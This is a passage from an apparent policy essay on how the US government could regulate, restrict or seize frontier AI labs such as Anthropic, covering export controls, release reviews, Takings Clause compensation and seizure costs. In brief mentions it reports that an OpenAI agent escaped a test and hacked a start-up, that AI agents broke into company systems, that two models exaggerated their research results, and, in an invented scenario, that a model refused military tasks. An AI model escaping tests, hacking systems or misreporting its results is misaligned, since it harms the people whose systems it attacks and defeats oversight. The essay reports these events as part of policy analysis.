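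Rozenshtein was somewhat less critical of the government. He thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face, unlike the supply-chain designation in March. He thought export law fits model weights best, because they are the actual technology. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on weights alone would affect few people other than the company's foreign employees. Commerce could also try to control dangerous answers, such as working attack code. That would justify cutting off all foreigners only if Anthropic's filters didn't work, and the two sides disagreed about whether they did.

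An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce withdrew the restriction a week later, so the courts may never rule on that claim. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that runs export controls, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that no such review was needed. A single department could therefore remove a leading model from the world market.

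The legal doubts made no difference in the short run, because Anthropic complied within hours. A lab that thinks an order is unlawful still can't safely ignore it, and because a frontier model loses its lead within months, winning a lawsuit a year later would help the lab little.

### What the government gained in eighteen days

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he wrote that the company no longer needed a licence for either Mythos 5 or Fable 5, which ended the restriction after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was back on sale the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick said the government had spent the time making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

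Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refused harmless programming requests more often. It promised the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and said its staff would work alongside the government's testers. It also promised to report serious failures of its safeguards quickly and to set aside a significant amount of compute for government testing and research. Some of this continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation, so not all of it resulted from the restriction.

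The company kept its owners, its weights and its plans for the next model, and its older models stayed on sale throughout. The government had shown that it could stop a release and had obtained some useful promises. But the law it used can only prevent a lab from supplying a model, and a ban on supplying foreigners doesn't directly help armed forces that depend on a model the lab won't give them.

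Export controls might indirectly help a government obtain AI for military use. In October Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, vowed to use export controls and other executive tools on AI companies that didn't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Foreign customers matter much more to the labs than the Pentagon's contracts, which are too small to give it much influence. A lab that faced losing those customers might accept military terms it had previously refused.

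Used this way, export controls would become a tool for compelling labs. They would also be harder to defend in court, because the regulation requires a risk that foreign military intelligence will obtain the technology, and a dispute over contract terms doesn't create that risk. Anthropic had already persuaded Judge Lin that the government blacklisted it in retaliation for criticism. Still, Michael's threat could work even if no court ever upheld it, as long as the labs believed he would carry it out before defending it in court.

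### Voluntary tests that are hard to refuse

President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a voluntary release review. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models", after classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

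The White House originally proposed 90 days. It postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May because of concerns about American competitiveness, and Trump signed the shorter version in private, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

A voluntary review lets the government learn about a model before its release and prepare its own networks for it. The developer still decides whether to release the model, and can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could miss dangerous models if large developers stay out, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short.

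The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for new models. Ten days after Trump signed it, Commerce imposed a licence requirement on Fable 5. This was legally compatible with the order, which left agencies' existing powers alone, but it showed every other lab what might happen to a model that officials disliked. Before the month was over, the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The government did not need a letter from Commerce to make this request.

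*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finished the testing framework at the beginning of August. AI agents had broken into companies' systems a few weeks earlier. The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*. Outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered, or whether it prevented labs from sharing models with foreign governments.

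Conner's description seems right to me only if labs think they can't refuse, and the events of June gave them good reason to think so.

In September, Trump proposed an "AI Force" on social media and wrote of the industry that "we will cherish it, help it, and watch over it", according to Graham (2026), in *Trump floats ‘AI Force’ to boost industry*. On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Its members include Emil Michael, the official who had fought Anthropic over its contract. A task force doesn't in itself give officials any new legal power over a company, but given Clayton's job and Michael's history with Anthropic, it is reasonable to expect this one to treat the labs as a security matter first.

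### Proposals for a legal power to stop a model

Dario Amodei has asked for stronger government powers than the White House has claimed. In an essay published shortly before the June letter, he argued that the government should be able to block a model's deployment if outside assessors found unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Anthropic repeated the point when it complied with the letter, complaining that the order didn't follow a transparent and fair process.

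In November Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the labs and let the government block risky training. A lab would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The power to block training matters most for the question of ownership. Seized weights soon go out of date, but a state that can stop a training run has some control over the model that will replace them. Amodei would give officials that control while shareholders kept ownership of the lab. However, officials could only forbid a run, not order a lab to train the model that the armed forces wanted.

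Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", the term for a company shaping regulation to suit itself, usually at the expense of smaller competitors. He has a point about the assessments and the resident evaluators, which a rich lab can afford more easily than a start-up. But the waiting period would mainly slow down whoever has the strongest model, which is often Anthropic. It would be odd for a company to lobby for a rule that helps its rivals catch up, unless it was worried about the risk or expected to be the one catching up.

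Congress has considered other ways of stopping a model. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act after an OpenAI agent escaped from a test in July and hacked a technology start-up, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Even after this incident, they proposed a power to shut systems down, a much weaker measure than taking over the company responsible.

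An older bill, the US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), does mention nationalisation. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would cover any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to join an Energy Department testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who deployed a covered system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

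The programme's duties would include drawing up options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", if artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise. Officials would have to study nationalisation, but the bill wouldn't let them carry it out. Within 360 days of the bill's passage, the energy secretary would also have to send Congress a recommendation for permanent oversight, with yearly updates after that. Senator Blackburn's draft bill uses the same words about nationalisation.

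The bill bans deployment only by developers that don't cooperate with the tests, so a developer that took part and supplied the material could still deploy a model that had done badly in them. The minimum fine comes to $365 million a year. That is less than 1 percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in May, which Lichtenberg puts at nearly $47 billion.

On the other hand, the bill could leave the government with a copy of every leading model's weights, though only so that officials can test the models. In an emergency, the government would need a change in the law or a bold legal opinion to use the weights for anything else, but it wouldn't have to seize them.

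### Shares without command

The US federal government became Intel's largest shareholder in August 2025. It acquired 433 million shares, or 9.9 percent of the company, for $8.9 billion, according to *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026). Much of the money came from grants the government had already promised Intel under a law to support chip making. By November 2026 the government had stakes in 40 companies, in industries including critical minerals, quantum computing and nuclear energy, up from roughly 20 companies in early June by the Cato Institute's estimate.

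Klaassen calls these stakes "bids for control, without an exit strategy" and contrasts them with earlier bailouts. Officials may want control, but a small shareholding doesn't give it to them. Shareholders mostly elect directors and vote on a few major decisions. The directors choose the managers, and the managers decide what to make and whom to sell it to. An owner with 9.9 percent of the votes can't outvote the others or give orders to employees.

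The government could have more influence than its votes alone would give it, because it is also a customer and a regulator. An executive may listen carefully to a shareholder that can cancel the company's contracts or block its exports. But most of that influence comes from the contracts and the export rules, so the government would have it without the shares.

A "golden share" lets its holder block particular decisions, however little of the company it owns, and the government's portfolio includes some. In an AI lab, a golden share might let the government veto a sale to foreigners, the release of a dangerous model or the cancellation of a military contract. The government could only block decisions this way; to direct the company, it would need the right to appoint most of the board.

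A government could get closer to controlling Anthropic by gaining the right to choose the trustees who elect most of its directors. Buying shares on the stock exchange would give it less control, because the founders' special share carries just over half of the general vote.

Bernie Sanders's bill would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, receive the dividends, and have votes and board seats. At most companies, half of the shares would be enough to block almost anything. At Anthropic, half of the ordinary shares would carry only about a quarter of the general vote, unless the law also overrode the founders' special share. The bill could still achieve Sanders's main purpose there, which is to obtain half the wealth.

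President Trump, too, seems to have been interested in stakes mainly for financial reasons. On 5 June, three days after Sanders announced his bill, Trump told reporters that the government might take shares in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and that a partnership with the public "would be a beautiful thing". He said he had been discussing the idea with the companies, but four people quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* said some of the leading ones were surprised to hear this. Sacks had objected that morning that nationalising AI would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could lead to Chinese-style social control.

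By early December, there was no public sign that the government had acquired a stake in any of the three labs. The Intel deal would be hard to copy because the labs have no large unpaid grants for the government to convert into shares. The government would have to find the money to buy shares, persuade the companies to give it some, as Sam Altman has suggested, or pass something like Sanders's tax.

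A stake would also give the government conflicting interests. If it had owned part of Anthropic in June, taking Fable 5 off the market would have damaged its own investment. It might have hesitated to do so, or been suspected of favouring its own company when it reviewed a competitor's model. This is a problem for the argument that the state should own a stake in AI to keep the technology safe.

### The cost in foreign customers

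The June restriction showed foreign customers that they could suddenly lose access to an American model. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government users in allied countries were cut off without warning and had no remedy in their contracts. They advise states that depend on foreign models to hedge, partly by using open-weight models, which nobody can switch off once a customer has downloaded them. Chinese companies now lead in making open-weight models.

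How well open-weight models substitute for closed ones depends on the task. Woodward and Rogoyski report a British and American assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July. On a set of 41 recent flaws in widely used browser software, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models managed about 20. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less out of them.

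A foreign intelligence service would lose a great deal by switching to Kimi K3, but a bank that wanted an assistant for its programmers might lose much less. Banks and other ordinary businesses provide most of the American labs' revenue. If enough of them switched, the labs would have less money to train their next models, and American reviews would cover less of the world's AI.

The administration was trying to win such customers at the same time. In November it planned to name Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among more than two dozen "national champions", according to *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI 'national champions'* (Stan, 2026). Lutnick, who had cut foreigners off from Fable 5, was due to announce the champions. The programme would package American chips and models for foreign buyers to keep them from choosing Chinese ones. An existing export programme offers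 selected packages federal financing and faster licence reviews, and had received 78 applications by July.

The plan is some evidence against a takeover, because a government that meant to seize Anthropic would have little reason to advertise it abroad as a private champion. The plan also makes Michael's threat harder to carry out. But the label gives a company no legal protection. Officials who had spent months promoting American AI still shut down a model when they thought they had a security reason.

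### Replacements for ownership, or steps towards it

The table compares what the government could do with each tool if the company did only what the law required.

| Tool | See a new model early | Stop a release | Make the lab supply the armed forces | Choose what the lab trains next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export control, as used in June | No | Yes, in practice for everyone | No, except by threatening foreign sales | No |
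| Voluntary review | Only if the lab agrees | No | No | No |
| Amodei's proposed law | Yes | Yes, if it includes the power he sought in June | No | It could forbid a run but not order one |
| Small ordinary shareholding | No | No | No | No |
| Golden share | If its terms say so | If its terms say so | It could stop the lab from cancelling a contract | It could block some plans |
| Full ownership | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the staff cooperate | Yes, if the staff cooperate |

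These tools are mostly useful for stopping things, so they can replace ownership fairly well if the government's main fear is that a dangerous model will reach criminals or China. In the June restriction, for example, officials stopped a release they objected to, obtained a new filter and some promises, and let Anthropic go back to business. It is hard to see what they would have gained by owning the company.

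Export controls, release reviews and state shareholdings do not ensure that a lab will build what the armed forces need. The US government can probably use the Defense Production Act to make a lab supply a model it already sells, but no tool short of ownership lets officials choose the next training run. A government that came to care mainly about that choice would have a reason to take ownership.

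The tools might also make a takeover easier, even if nobody intends that. Release reviews give the government staff who understand the models and a classified list of the ones that matter. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, it could also have the weights and plans for nationalisation. A government that already owns 10 percent of a lab has negotiated with the lab's lawyers and knows its accounts, so it may find it easier to buy more. These tools would let a government that wanted to nationalise a lab act sooner, though they don't give it a reason to do so.

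The most useful sign of whether these tools are replacing state ownership or leading to it is probably what officials ask the labs to do. Requests to delay a model or fix a safeguard suggest that the government is content to regulate. If officials instead started telling a lab how much compute to reserve for the military, or which abilities to train into its next model, they would be making an owner's decisions and might soon see little reason to leave the lab in private hands.

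It also matters whether controls end. Commerce lifted the Fable restriction after 18 days, which looks like regulation, but Klaassen sees no plan for the government to sell its 40 stakes. If the government took a stake in a lab and later added board seats or a golden share, the forecast of a gradual takeover would look much stronger. A law with clear standards would weaken that forecast, because labs would know what they had to do to stay in private hands and officials would have less need to improvise.

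Most of the government's actions toward the labs between June and December 2026 were aimed at testing, delaying or stopping models. The main exception was Michael's threat, which was meant to make labs cooperate. If a lab refused and accepted the loss of its foreign customers, he would have no stronger export threat left to make, and the armed forces still wouldn't have the model.

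## What a seizure would require and cost

If a lab refused military work and accepted the loss of its foreign customers, the American government would have to do without its models or take it over. A takeover would probably need an act of Congress. Buying Anthropic at its early December 2026 share price would also cost about as much as two years of American defence spending, and the researchers who gave the company its lead might leave.

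### Truman and the steel mills

The leading American case on seizing companies for military reasons dates from the Korean War. In April 1952, a few hours before a nationwide steel strike was due to begin, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The secretary told the companies' presidents to keep managing the mills on the government's behalf. The companies obeyed under protest and sued.

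Truman justified seizing the steel mills with much the same reasons that people now give for taking over AI. He said in his order that steel was indispensable for nearly all weapons and that American troops were fighting in Korea. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Justice Hugo Black wrote that the power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither gave it to Truman. Being commander-in-chief didn't give him that power either, because keeping labour disputes from stopping production was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities".

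Lawyers now rely more on the separate opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential acts into three categories according to what Congress had done. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, and Jackson thought courts should give such a seizure the benefit of nearly every doubt. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the pressure of events is likely to matter more than legal theory. The president's power is weakest when he goes against what Congress has said or implied.

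Jackson put the steel seizure in the weakest category. Congress had already passed laws on when the government could seize factories, and Truman hadn't used them. One law let the government take over a plant that disobeyed a compulsory order. Another, the Defense Production Act, still let it requisition property, but the government's lawyers called that procedure "much too cumbersome". In 1947 Congress had also rejected a proposal to let the government seize companies to prevent strikes.

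A president who seized an AI lab without a new law might have a slightly better case than Truman. Congress has not voted on seizing AI labs, so his lawyers could argue that he was acting in the "twilight zone", where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The company would reply that Congress let the requisition power expire in 1953, though a lapse that old is weaker evidence of what Congress wants than the 1947 vote was. The law on plants that disobey compulsory orders is still in the US Code and might apply to a lab that defied an order to supply the armed forces. But Congress wrote it with factories and mines in mind, and the government would have to persuade a court that it covers a trained model.

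Jackson also thought the armed forces may not seize people or property without a law, however "important or even essential" these may be for defence. He worried that a president could send troops abroad on his own authority and then use their needs to justify taking control of industry at home. But he supposed nobody would doubt that Congress could take over the supply of war materials. So under American law the president can't nationalise a technology just because it is militarily important, though Congress might let him for that reason.

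The steel case took less than eight weeks. On 30 April a district judge ordered the government to end the seizure, but an appeals court suspended his order the same day. The government kept the mills until the Supreme Court ruled against it on 2 June, and Truman then gave them back.

An AI lab would be much harder to give back. In eight weeks officials could copy the weights and read the code, and a judge couldn't make them forget what they had learned or make researchers who had resigned return. So a president who expected to lose in court might still gain something by going ahead. Judges who understood this would have more reason to block the seizure on the first day.

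### What counts as just compensation

The government would have to pay even if a law authorised the seizure. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment forbids it to take private property for public use without "just compensation". "Public use" is rarely an obstacle, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Takings Clause of the Constitution* (2023). In 2005 the Supreme Court allowed a city to take land from one private owner and transfer it to another to revive the local economy, so national defence would easily qualify. The clause also protects intangible property. Justia's *Just Compensation* explains that the government must pay for any contract rights it takes.

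Courts normally set compensation at fair market value, which is what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. They exclude value that depends on speculative schemes or imaginary uses. Government lawyers might argue that this rule excludes any part of a lab's share price that depends on AI nobody has built yet. But investors already pay for that prospect when they buy the shares, which is very strong evidence of what a willing buyer would pay.

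The government doesn't have to pay for value it created. When the government condemned a rancher's land, the Supreme Court held that it owed nothing for the value the land had gained from being next to federal pasture. Officials could perhaps argue that part of a lab's value comes from federal limits on selling chips to its Chinese competitors, though that would stretch the precedent a long way.

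Owners also bear most of the indirect losses that follow from a taking. One exception was a laundry that the government took over for the duration of the Second World War. The laundry lost its customers, and the court made the government pay for that loss too. If officials took over an AI lab for the length of a war and then returned it, the owners would surely cite this case.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court indicated in a 1974 case about the reorganisation of bankrupt railways that compensation might be acceptable in forms other than cash. Congress could therefore try to pay a lab's shareholders in government bonds, so that it would not have to find the money at once.

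Congress could remove most of the other legal obstacles. It could name the companies to be seized or set the conditions for a seizure, provide the money, let officials take possession before the price is settled, and override special voting shares. But it couldn't abolish the duty to pay, or set a price below what the courts consider just, without a constitutional amendment.

That rules out the confiscation Spencer Ackerman proposes in the subtitle of his article, which would give the owners "$20 and bus fare". The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a blog by law professors, cites the Takings Clause against Bernie Sanders's plan to take half of the big AI companies' shares as a tax. Sanders argues that the companies built their models on humanity's collective work without permission or payment. If he is right, writers and artists may have claims against the companies, but that does not seem to justify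 the government paying the owners less.

The same constitutional rules make control much cheaper than ownership. When New York City stopped a railway company from building a 53-storey office tower on top of Grand Central Terminal, the Supreme Court held that the city owed the company nothing, partly because the station could still earn a reasonable return. A regulation normally requires compensation only if its effect is severe, for instance if it leaves the owner with no economic use of the property. The Commerce Department paid Anthropic nothing when it forced Fable 5 off the market for 18 days. Officials who can get most of what they want through regulation therefore have a strong financial reason not to buy.

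### The price of Anthropic

Because Anthropic's shares trade on the stock market, the cost of buying the company is easy to estimate. The offer price of $83 a share implied a value of about $1.5 trillion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*, 2026). On 19 November, the first day of trading, the shares closed 17 percent above the offer price (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026), which put the company at about $1.75 trillion. By 4 December they were about 45 percent above the offer price (Forlini, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, 2026), which put it at roughly $2.2 trillion.

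| Date in 2026 | Share price | Whole company | 51 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83 | $1.5 trillion | $0.77 trillion |
| 19 November, close | $97 | $1.75 trillion | $0.89 trillion |
| Low point the following week | $73.85 | $1.3 trillion | $0.68 trillion |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | $1.9 trillion | $0.98 trillion |
| 4 December | about $120 | $2.2 trillion | $1.1 trillion |

The United States budgeted roughly $1 trillion for defence in fiscal 2026. At the December price, buying all of Anthropic, which is only one of several labs, would cost a little over two years of that budget, and a 51 percent stake would cost a little over one year.

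The cost would depend heavily on the valuation date. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) gives the low and the 30 November close in the table. In less than two weeks, the cost of buying the company rose by more than $800 billion, which is most of a year's defence budget. A government could save a great deal by acting after a fall, and Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders's plan applies only if investors reject the labs. But officials couldn't safely push the price down with threats and then buy, because courts generally disregard a fall in value caused by the planned taking.

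Shareholders might also ask for more than the market price, arguing that buyers of whole companies usually pay a premium. A 20 percent premium would add about $440 billion. Owning 51 percent of the ordinary shares wouldn't be enough to control Anthropic, because the founders' special share outvotes them.

The government would get some of its money back from Anthropic's cash. Mowshowitz found in the company's filing that it had $131 billion on hand in October, and the share sale and a private placement in November raised another $119.5 billion before expenses. The government would also take on the company's commitments. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) put these at $441 billion, while Mowshowitz counted roughly $800 billion for compute alone. The share price already reflects these commitments because investors expect revenue from customers to cover them. If customers left after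 a seizure, taxpayers would have to cover the commitments without that revenue.

The cost of a seizure depends on what happens to the value of the business as well as on the price paid. A government that paid $2.2 trillion for a business and kept it worth that much would be no poorer on paper, though it would have borrowed a great deal. It would lose money to the extent that the seizure made the business worth less.

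### Cheaper things to seize

Porcaro suggests that the government could take control of Anthropic for far less by seizing only two shares: the founders' special share and the one that lets the trustees choose most of the board. Neither gives its holder any claim on profits, so a court might put a fairly low price on them. He thinks ordinary shareholders would have a weak case, because Anthropic's legal form allows it to put its public purpose ahead of profit and the company warned them about this in its filing. The government may be able to take control of OpenAI in a similar way, since a nonprofit that holds 26 percent of its stock appoints the whole board.

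Porcaro calls this approach novel and expects lawsuits. It would probably cost more than it seems, because the right to run a $2 trillion company is worth a lot to a willing buyer, even without a share of the profits. If the government takes part of someone's property and the rest loses value, it may have to pay for that loss too, so the founders could also claim compensation for a fall in the value of their ordinary shares. Still, the bill could be much smaller than $2.2 trillion, and this may be the cheapest way for the government to get a say over the next training run.

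A copy of the weights would cost even less. Weights are a trade secret, and the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property in a 1984 case. Monsanto had given the government pesticide data under a legal promise of confidentiality, and the court held that disclosing the data would be a taking. But a company has to show that a real secret is at risk. Elon Musk's xAI argued that a California law requiring it to publish information about its training data was a taking. Lawfare reports that in March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law because xAI hadn't shown that such high-level disclosures threatened any trade secret. Model weights are a much clearer case of a secret at risk, so the government would almost certainly have to pay for them.

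The government might not have to pay much for a copy of an Anthropic model, because the company would keep its own copy and go on selling access to it. Anthropic's annualised revenue in May was nearly $47 billion. Even if the taking cost it all of its revenue for six months, an assumption very generous to the company, the government would owe about $24 billion, roughly 1 percent of the price of the whole company. The armed forces could use that model whatever Anthropic later decided, but they would have no claim to its next one.

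Data centres would be useful to a government that had its own researchers or could give the computers to a friendlier lab. Since Anthropic rents its computers, officials could take over its leases and leave the buildings with their owners. Anthropic had about $70 billion of compute bills due over the twelve months after it went public. If that is close to a fair rent, a year of its computing capacity would cost about 3 percent of the price of the company, plus whatever a court awarded for lost customers. The Defense Production Act might allow the government to monopolise computing power, though Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that it is contested whether this is feasible.

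### Hallard on destroying what you capture

All of these prices are based on the assumption that the company would still work after the government took it. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, Hallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, argues that it might not. He leaves the law aside and assumes that a determined government will find some way to get what it wants.

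Hallard mainly argues that nobody has a reliable method for building a leading model. A steel mill can go on making steel under a new owner because people know how to make steel. AI researchers, by contrast, make large bets on training runs, relying on little more than judgement and luck, and don't always understand why one succeeded. Some of the most valuable knowledge has never been written down. He also argues that a few specific people can make the difference between a leading lab and an average one. Many of them are already rich, and California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements. He points out that Meta offered researchers from rival labs tens of millions of dollars each and still hadn't caught up.

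To show how coercion could go wrong, he imagines the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic escalating. The government first gets to use the model it already has on its own terms, but within three months that model is no longer among the best. It then gets the newest model, which refuses some military tasks because of how Anthropic trained it. After a legal fight, the government forces the company to train the model to stop refusing those tasks.

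The staff comply, but they stop working late and start protecting themselves with paperwork, and the job takes twice as long as it should. Three or four senior researchers leave within a month, probably starting with those who work on making models safe. Their colleagues have to reorganise and learn unfamiliar systems. Investors begin to worry that the state will take what they have paid for, so the company finds it harder to raise money for the computers it has promised to rent. The government offers loan guarantees and asks for board seats in return. It also brings in secret work, which requires security clearances and divides the staff. Customers notice that the product is falling behind and leave, so the lab loses the data it used to improve its models. In the end the government controls a company that has lost its lead to American competitors, foreign labs or open-weight developers.

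Hallard calls his scenario a thought experiment and says that he invented the specifics. He expected that the threat of government involvement would start to deprive a lab of funding, but Anthropic's valuation rose after the Pentagon blacklisted it. Investors may not have believed that the government would go further, so we can't infer from this how they would react to an actual seizure.

The damage to American power also depends on who takes the lead. If the government seized only Anthropic and OpenAI overtook it, the Pentagon could buy from OpenAI, and the country would lose much less than Anthropic's shareholders would. The damage would be greater if the government took over every leading lab at once. Researchers might then be more likely to stay, because they would have no American competitor to join, but any slowdown would help China gain on the United States.

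### What the Manhattan Project had to offer scientists

People who think a state could run a frontier lab often point to the Manhattan Project, where the American government assembled many of the world's best physicists and had a working bomb within about three years. The project's history partly supports Hallard. The army wanted the scientists at Los Alamos to become officers, but gave way when the physicists Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher objected that nobody could do good research under military discipline. Los Alamos opened in 1943 as a civilian laboratory managed by the University of California. Bacher joined on the condition that his letter of acceptance would also count as his resignation on the day the army took over.

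The Manhattan Project's scientists accepted isolation, secrecy and censored letters because most feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Several had fled the Nazis. Joseph Rotblat left at the end of 1944 after learning that the Germans had given up, but hardly anyone followed him. So experts may work hard for a government, under conditions they dislike, if they share its fear of an enemy.

The Manhattan Project recruited people for a new job, while a seizure would take over an employer that many of its staff chose because they liked how it was run. A physicist in 1943 also had few attractive alternatives, since universities were emptying and most other research served the war too. An AI researcher with millions of dollars in shares could retire. France faced a similar problem with its aircraft designers in 1936 and solved it by paying them extremely well.

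How many researchers stayed would depend heavily on why the government seized the lab. If Congress acted after a foreign attack, many might stay out of patriotism or fear. If a president took the company over because it had refused to help with surveillance, the people who had joined it for its principles would probably leave first.

### If AI can do the research

Hallard himself gives the best reply to his argument, crediting it to Herbie Bradley. The labs are trying to automate their own research. Government pressure would cripple a lab that needs 200 irreplaceable people, because they could walk out. If 15 executives directed mostly automated research instead, the lab would look more like an ordinary defence contractor. Governments know how to put pressure on executives, whom they can replace, threaten with personal liability or supervise by putting officials on the board. Hallard thinks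 that, in the long run, the government will most likely wait until automation has replaced the staff who could walk out.

Anthropic seems to be moving towards having AI develop better AI. Mowshowitz reads its filing as saying that the core of its business plan is to "close the loop" in this way, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

The 2026 evidence on how close the labs are is mixed. In *TasteVal*, published in October, Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research problems. Claude chose the experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and Claude drew the conclusions. Claude used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each problem, and this measure had been doubling about every three months. In August, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that AI agents had found better ways to reduce ten known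 faults in small models than 28 experienced researchers had suggested.

AI was much weaker at original work in other tests. Also in October, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both exaggerated their results. In July, Kirgis and colleagues had AI agents do all the engineering on two unpublished research questions. The researchers who had worked on those questions rejected both answers.

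AI seems to do best when a problem is well defined and someone can measure the answer. So a state that seized a lab in December 2026 could probably keep improving the existing models for a while, even if many of the staff left. It would have more trouble finding the next important idea, and it could hardly count on the lab keeping its lead. But if the trend in Jaffe and Sherburn's results continues, this could change within a year or two.

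But automation can also work against the state. If each model speeds up work on the next one, a lab that loses three months to lawsuits and reorganisation falls further behind than it would have before. The government would also rely on models that the former staff had trained, and those models might refuse some of the work, as in Hallard's story. And once research depended more on computers than on people, a government might do better to take over data centres than companies.

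### When a seizure would be worth it

A government that thought carefully would compare ownership with the next best tool, such as a contract, a compulsory order or a copy of the weights. It should seize a lab only if the added assurance from owning it is worth more than the compensation plus the lost progress:

(chance of failure with the next best tool − chance of failure under ownership) × harm from failure > net compensation + lost progress

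"Failure" here means the armed forces lack a model when they need it. Net compensation is what the government pays minus what the business is still worth afterwards. All the numbers below are invented to show how the inequality works. In the peacetime case, several labs sell similar models and one of them refuses. In the wartime case, only one lab has a model that the armed forces badly need, and it refuses to provide the next version.

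| Invented input | Peacetime | Wartime |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure with the next best tool | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of failure under ownership | 3% | 30% |
| Harm from failure | $5 trillion | $20 trillion |
| **Value of the added assurance** | **$0.1 trillion** | **$6 trillion** |
| Net compensation | $1 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Lost progress | $0.5 trillion | $2 trillion |
| **Total cost** | **$1.5 trillion** | **$3.5 trillion** |
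| Decision | Don't seize | Seize |

Compensation doesn't change the conclusion in either case, though it gets most of the attention in public arguments. In peacetime, a seizure would be a mistake even if the government paid nothing, because the lost progress alone is worth five times the added assurance. In wartime, a seizure would still be worth it even if the government paid the full $2.2 trillion and the business then became worthless, which would raise the total cost to $4.2 trillion.

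The difference between the two chances of failure affects the decision much more. In the wartime case it is 30 percentage points, and seizure stops being worthwhile if it falls below 17.5, which could easily happen. If so many researchers resigned that ownership failed half the time, the difference would be only 10 points. It would also be 10 points if a copy of the weights reduced the chance of failure without ownership to 40 percent. If a second lab offered a similar model, bringing that chance down to 10 percent, seizing the first lab would make the armed forces worse off.

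In the wartime example, a seizure stops being worthwhile if the harm from failure is less than about $12 trillion. Someone who believes, like Noah Smith, that a private lab could one day overpower the state would put the harm so high that almost any gain in assurance would justify the price, but they would still need to show that government ownership provides that gain.

Research automation would make a seizure more attractive in the wartime case. Suppose it reduced the chance of failure under ownership from 30 to 15 percent, because the lab needed fewer people, but also doubled the value of the lost progress. The added assurance would be worth $9 trillion and the cost would be $5.5 trillion.

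Real governments won't calculate this neatly. The officials who want a lab don't pay for it themselves, and in a war they may not wait for an estimate. The estimate they are most likely to get wrong is the chance that the lab would fail under government ownership, since no government has ever run a frontier lab. Officials who think taking over a lab is like buying a steel mill will greatly underestimate that risk.

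## China and the states without leading AI companies

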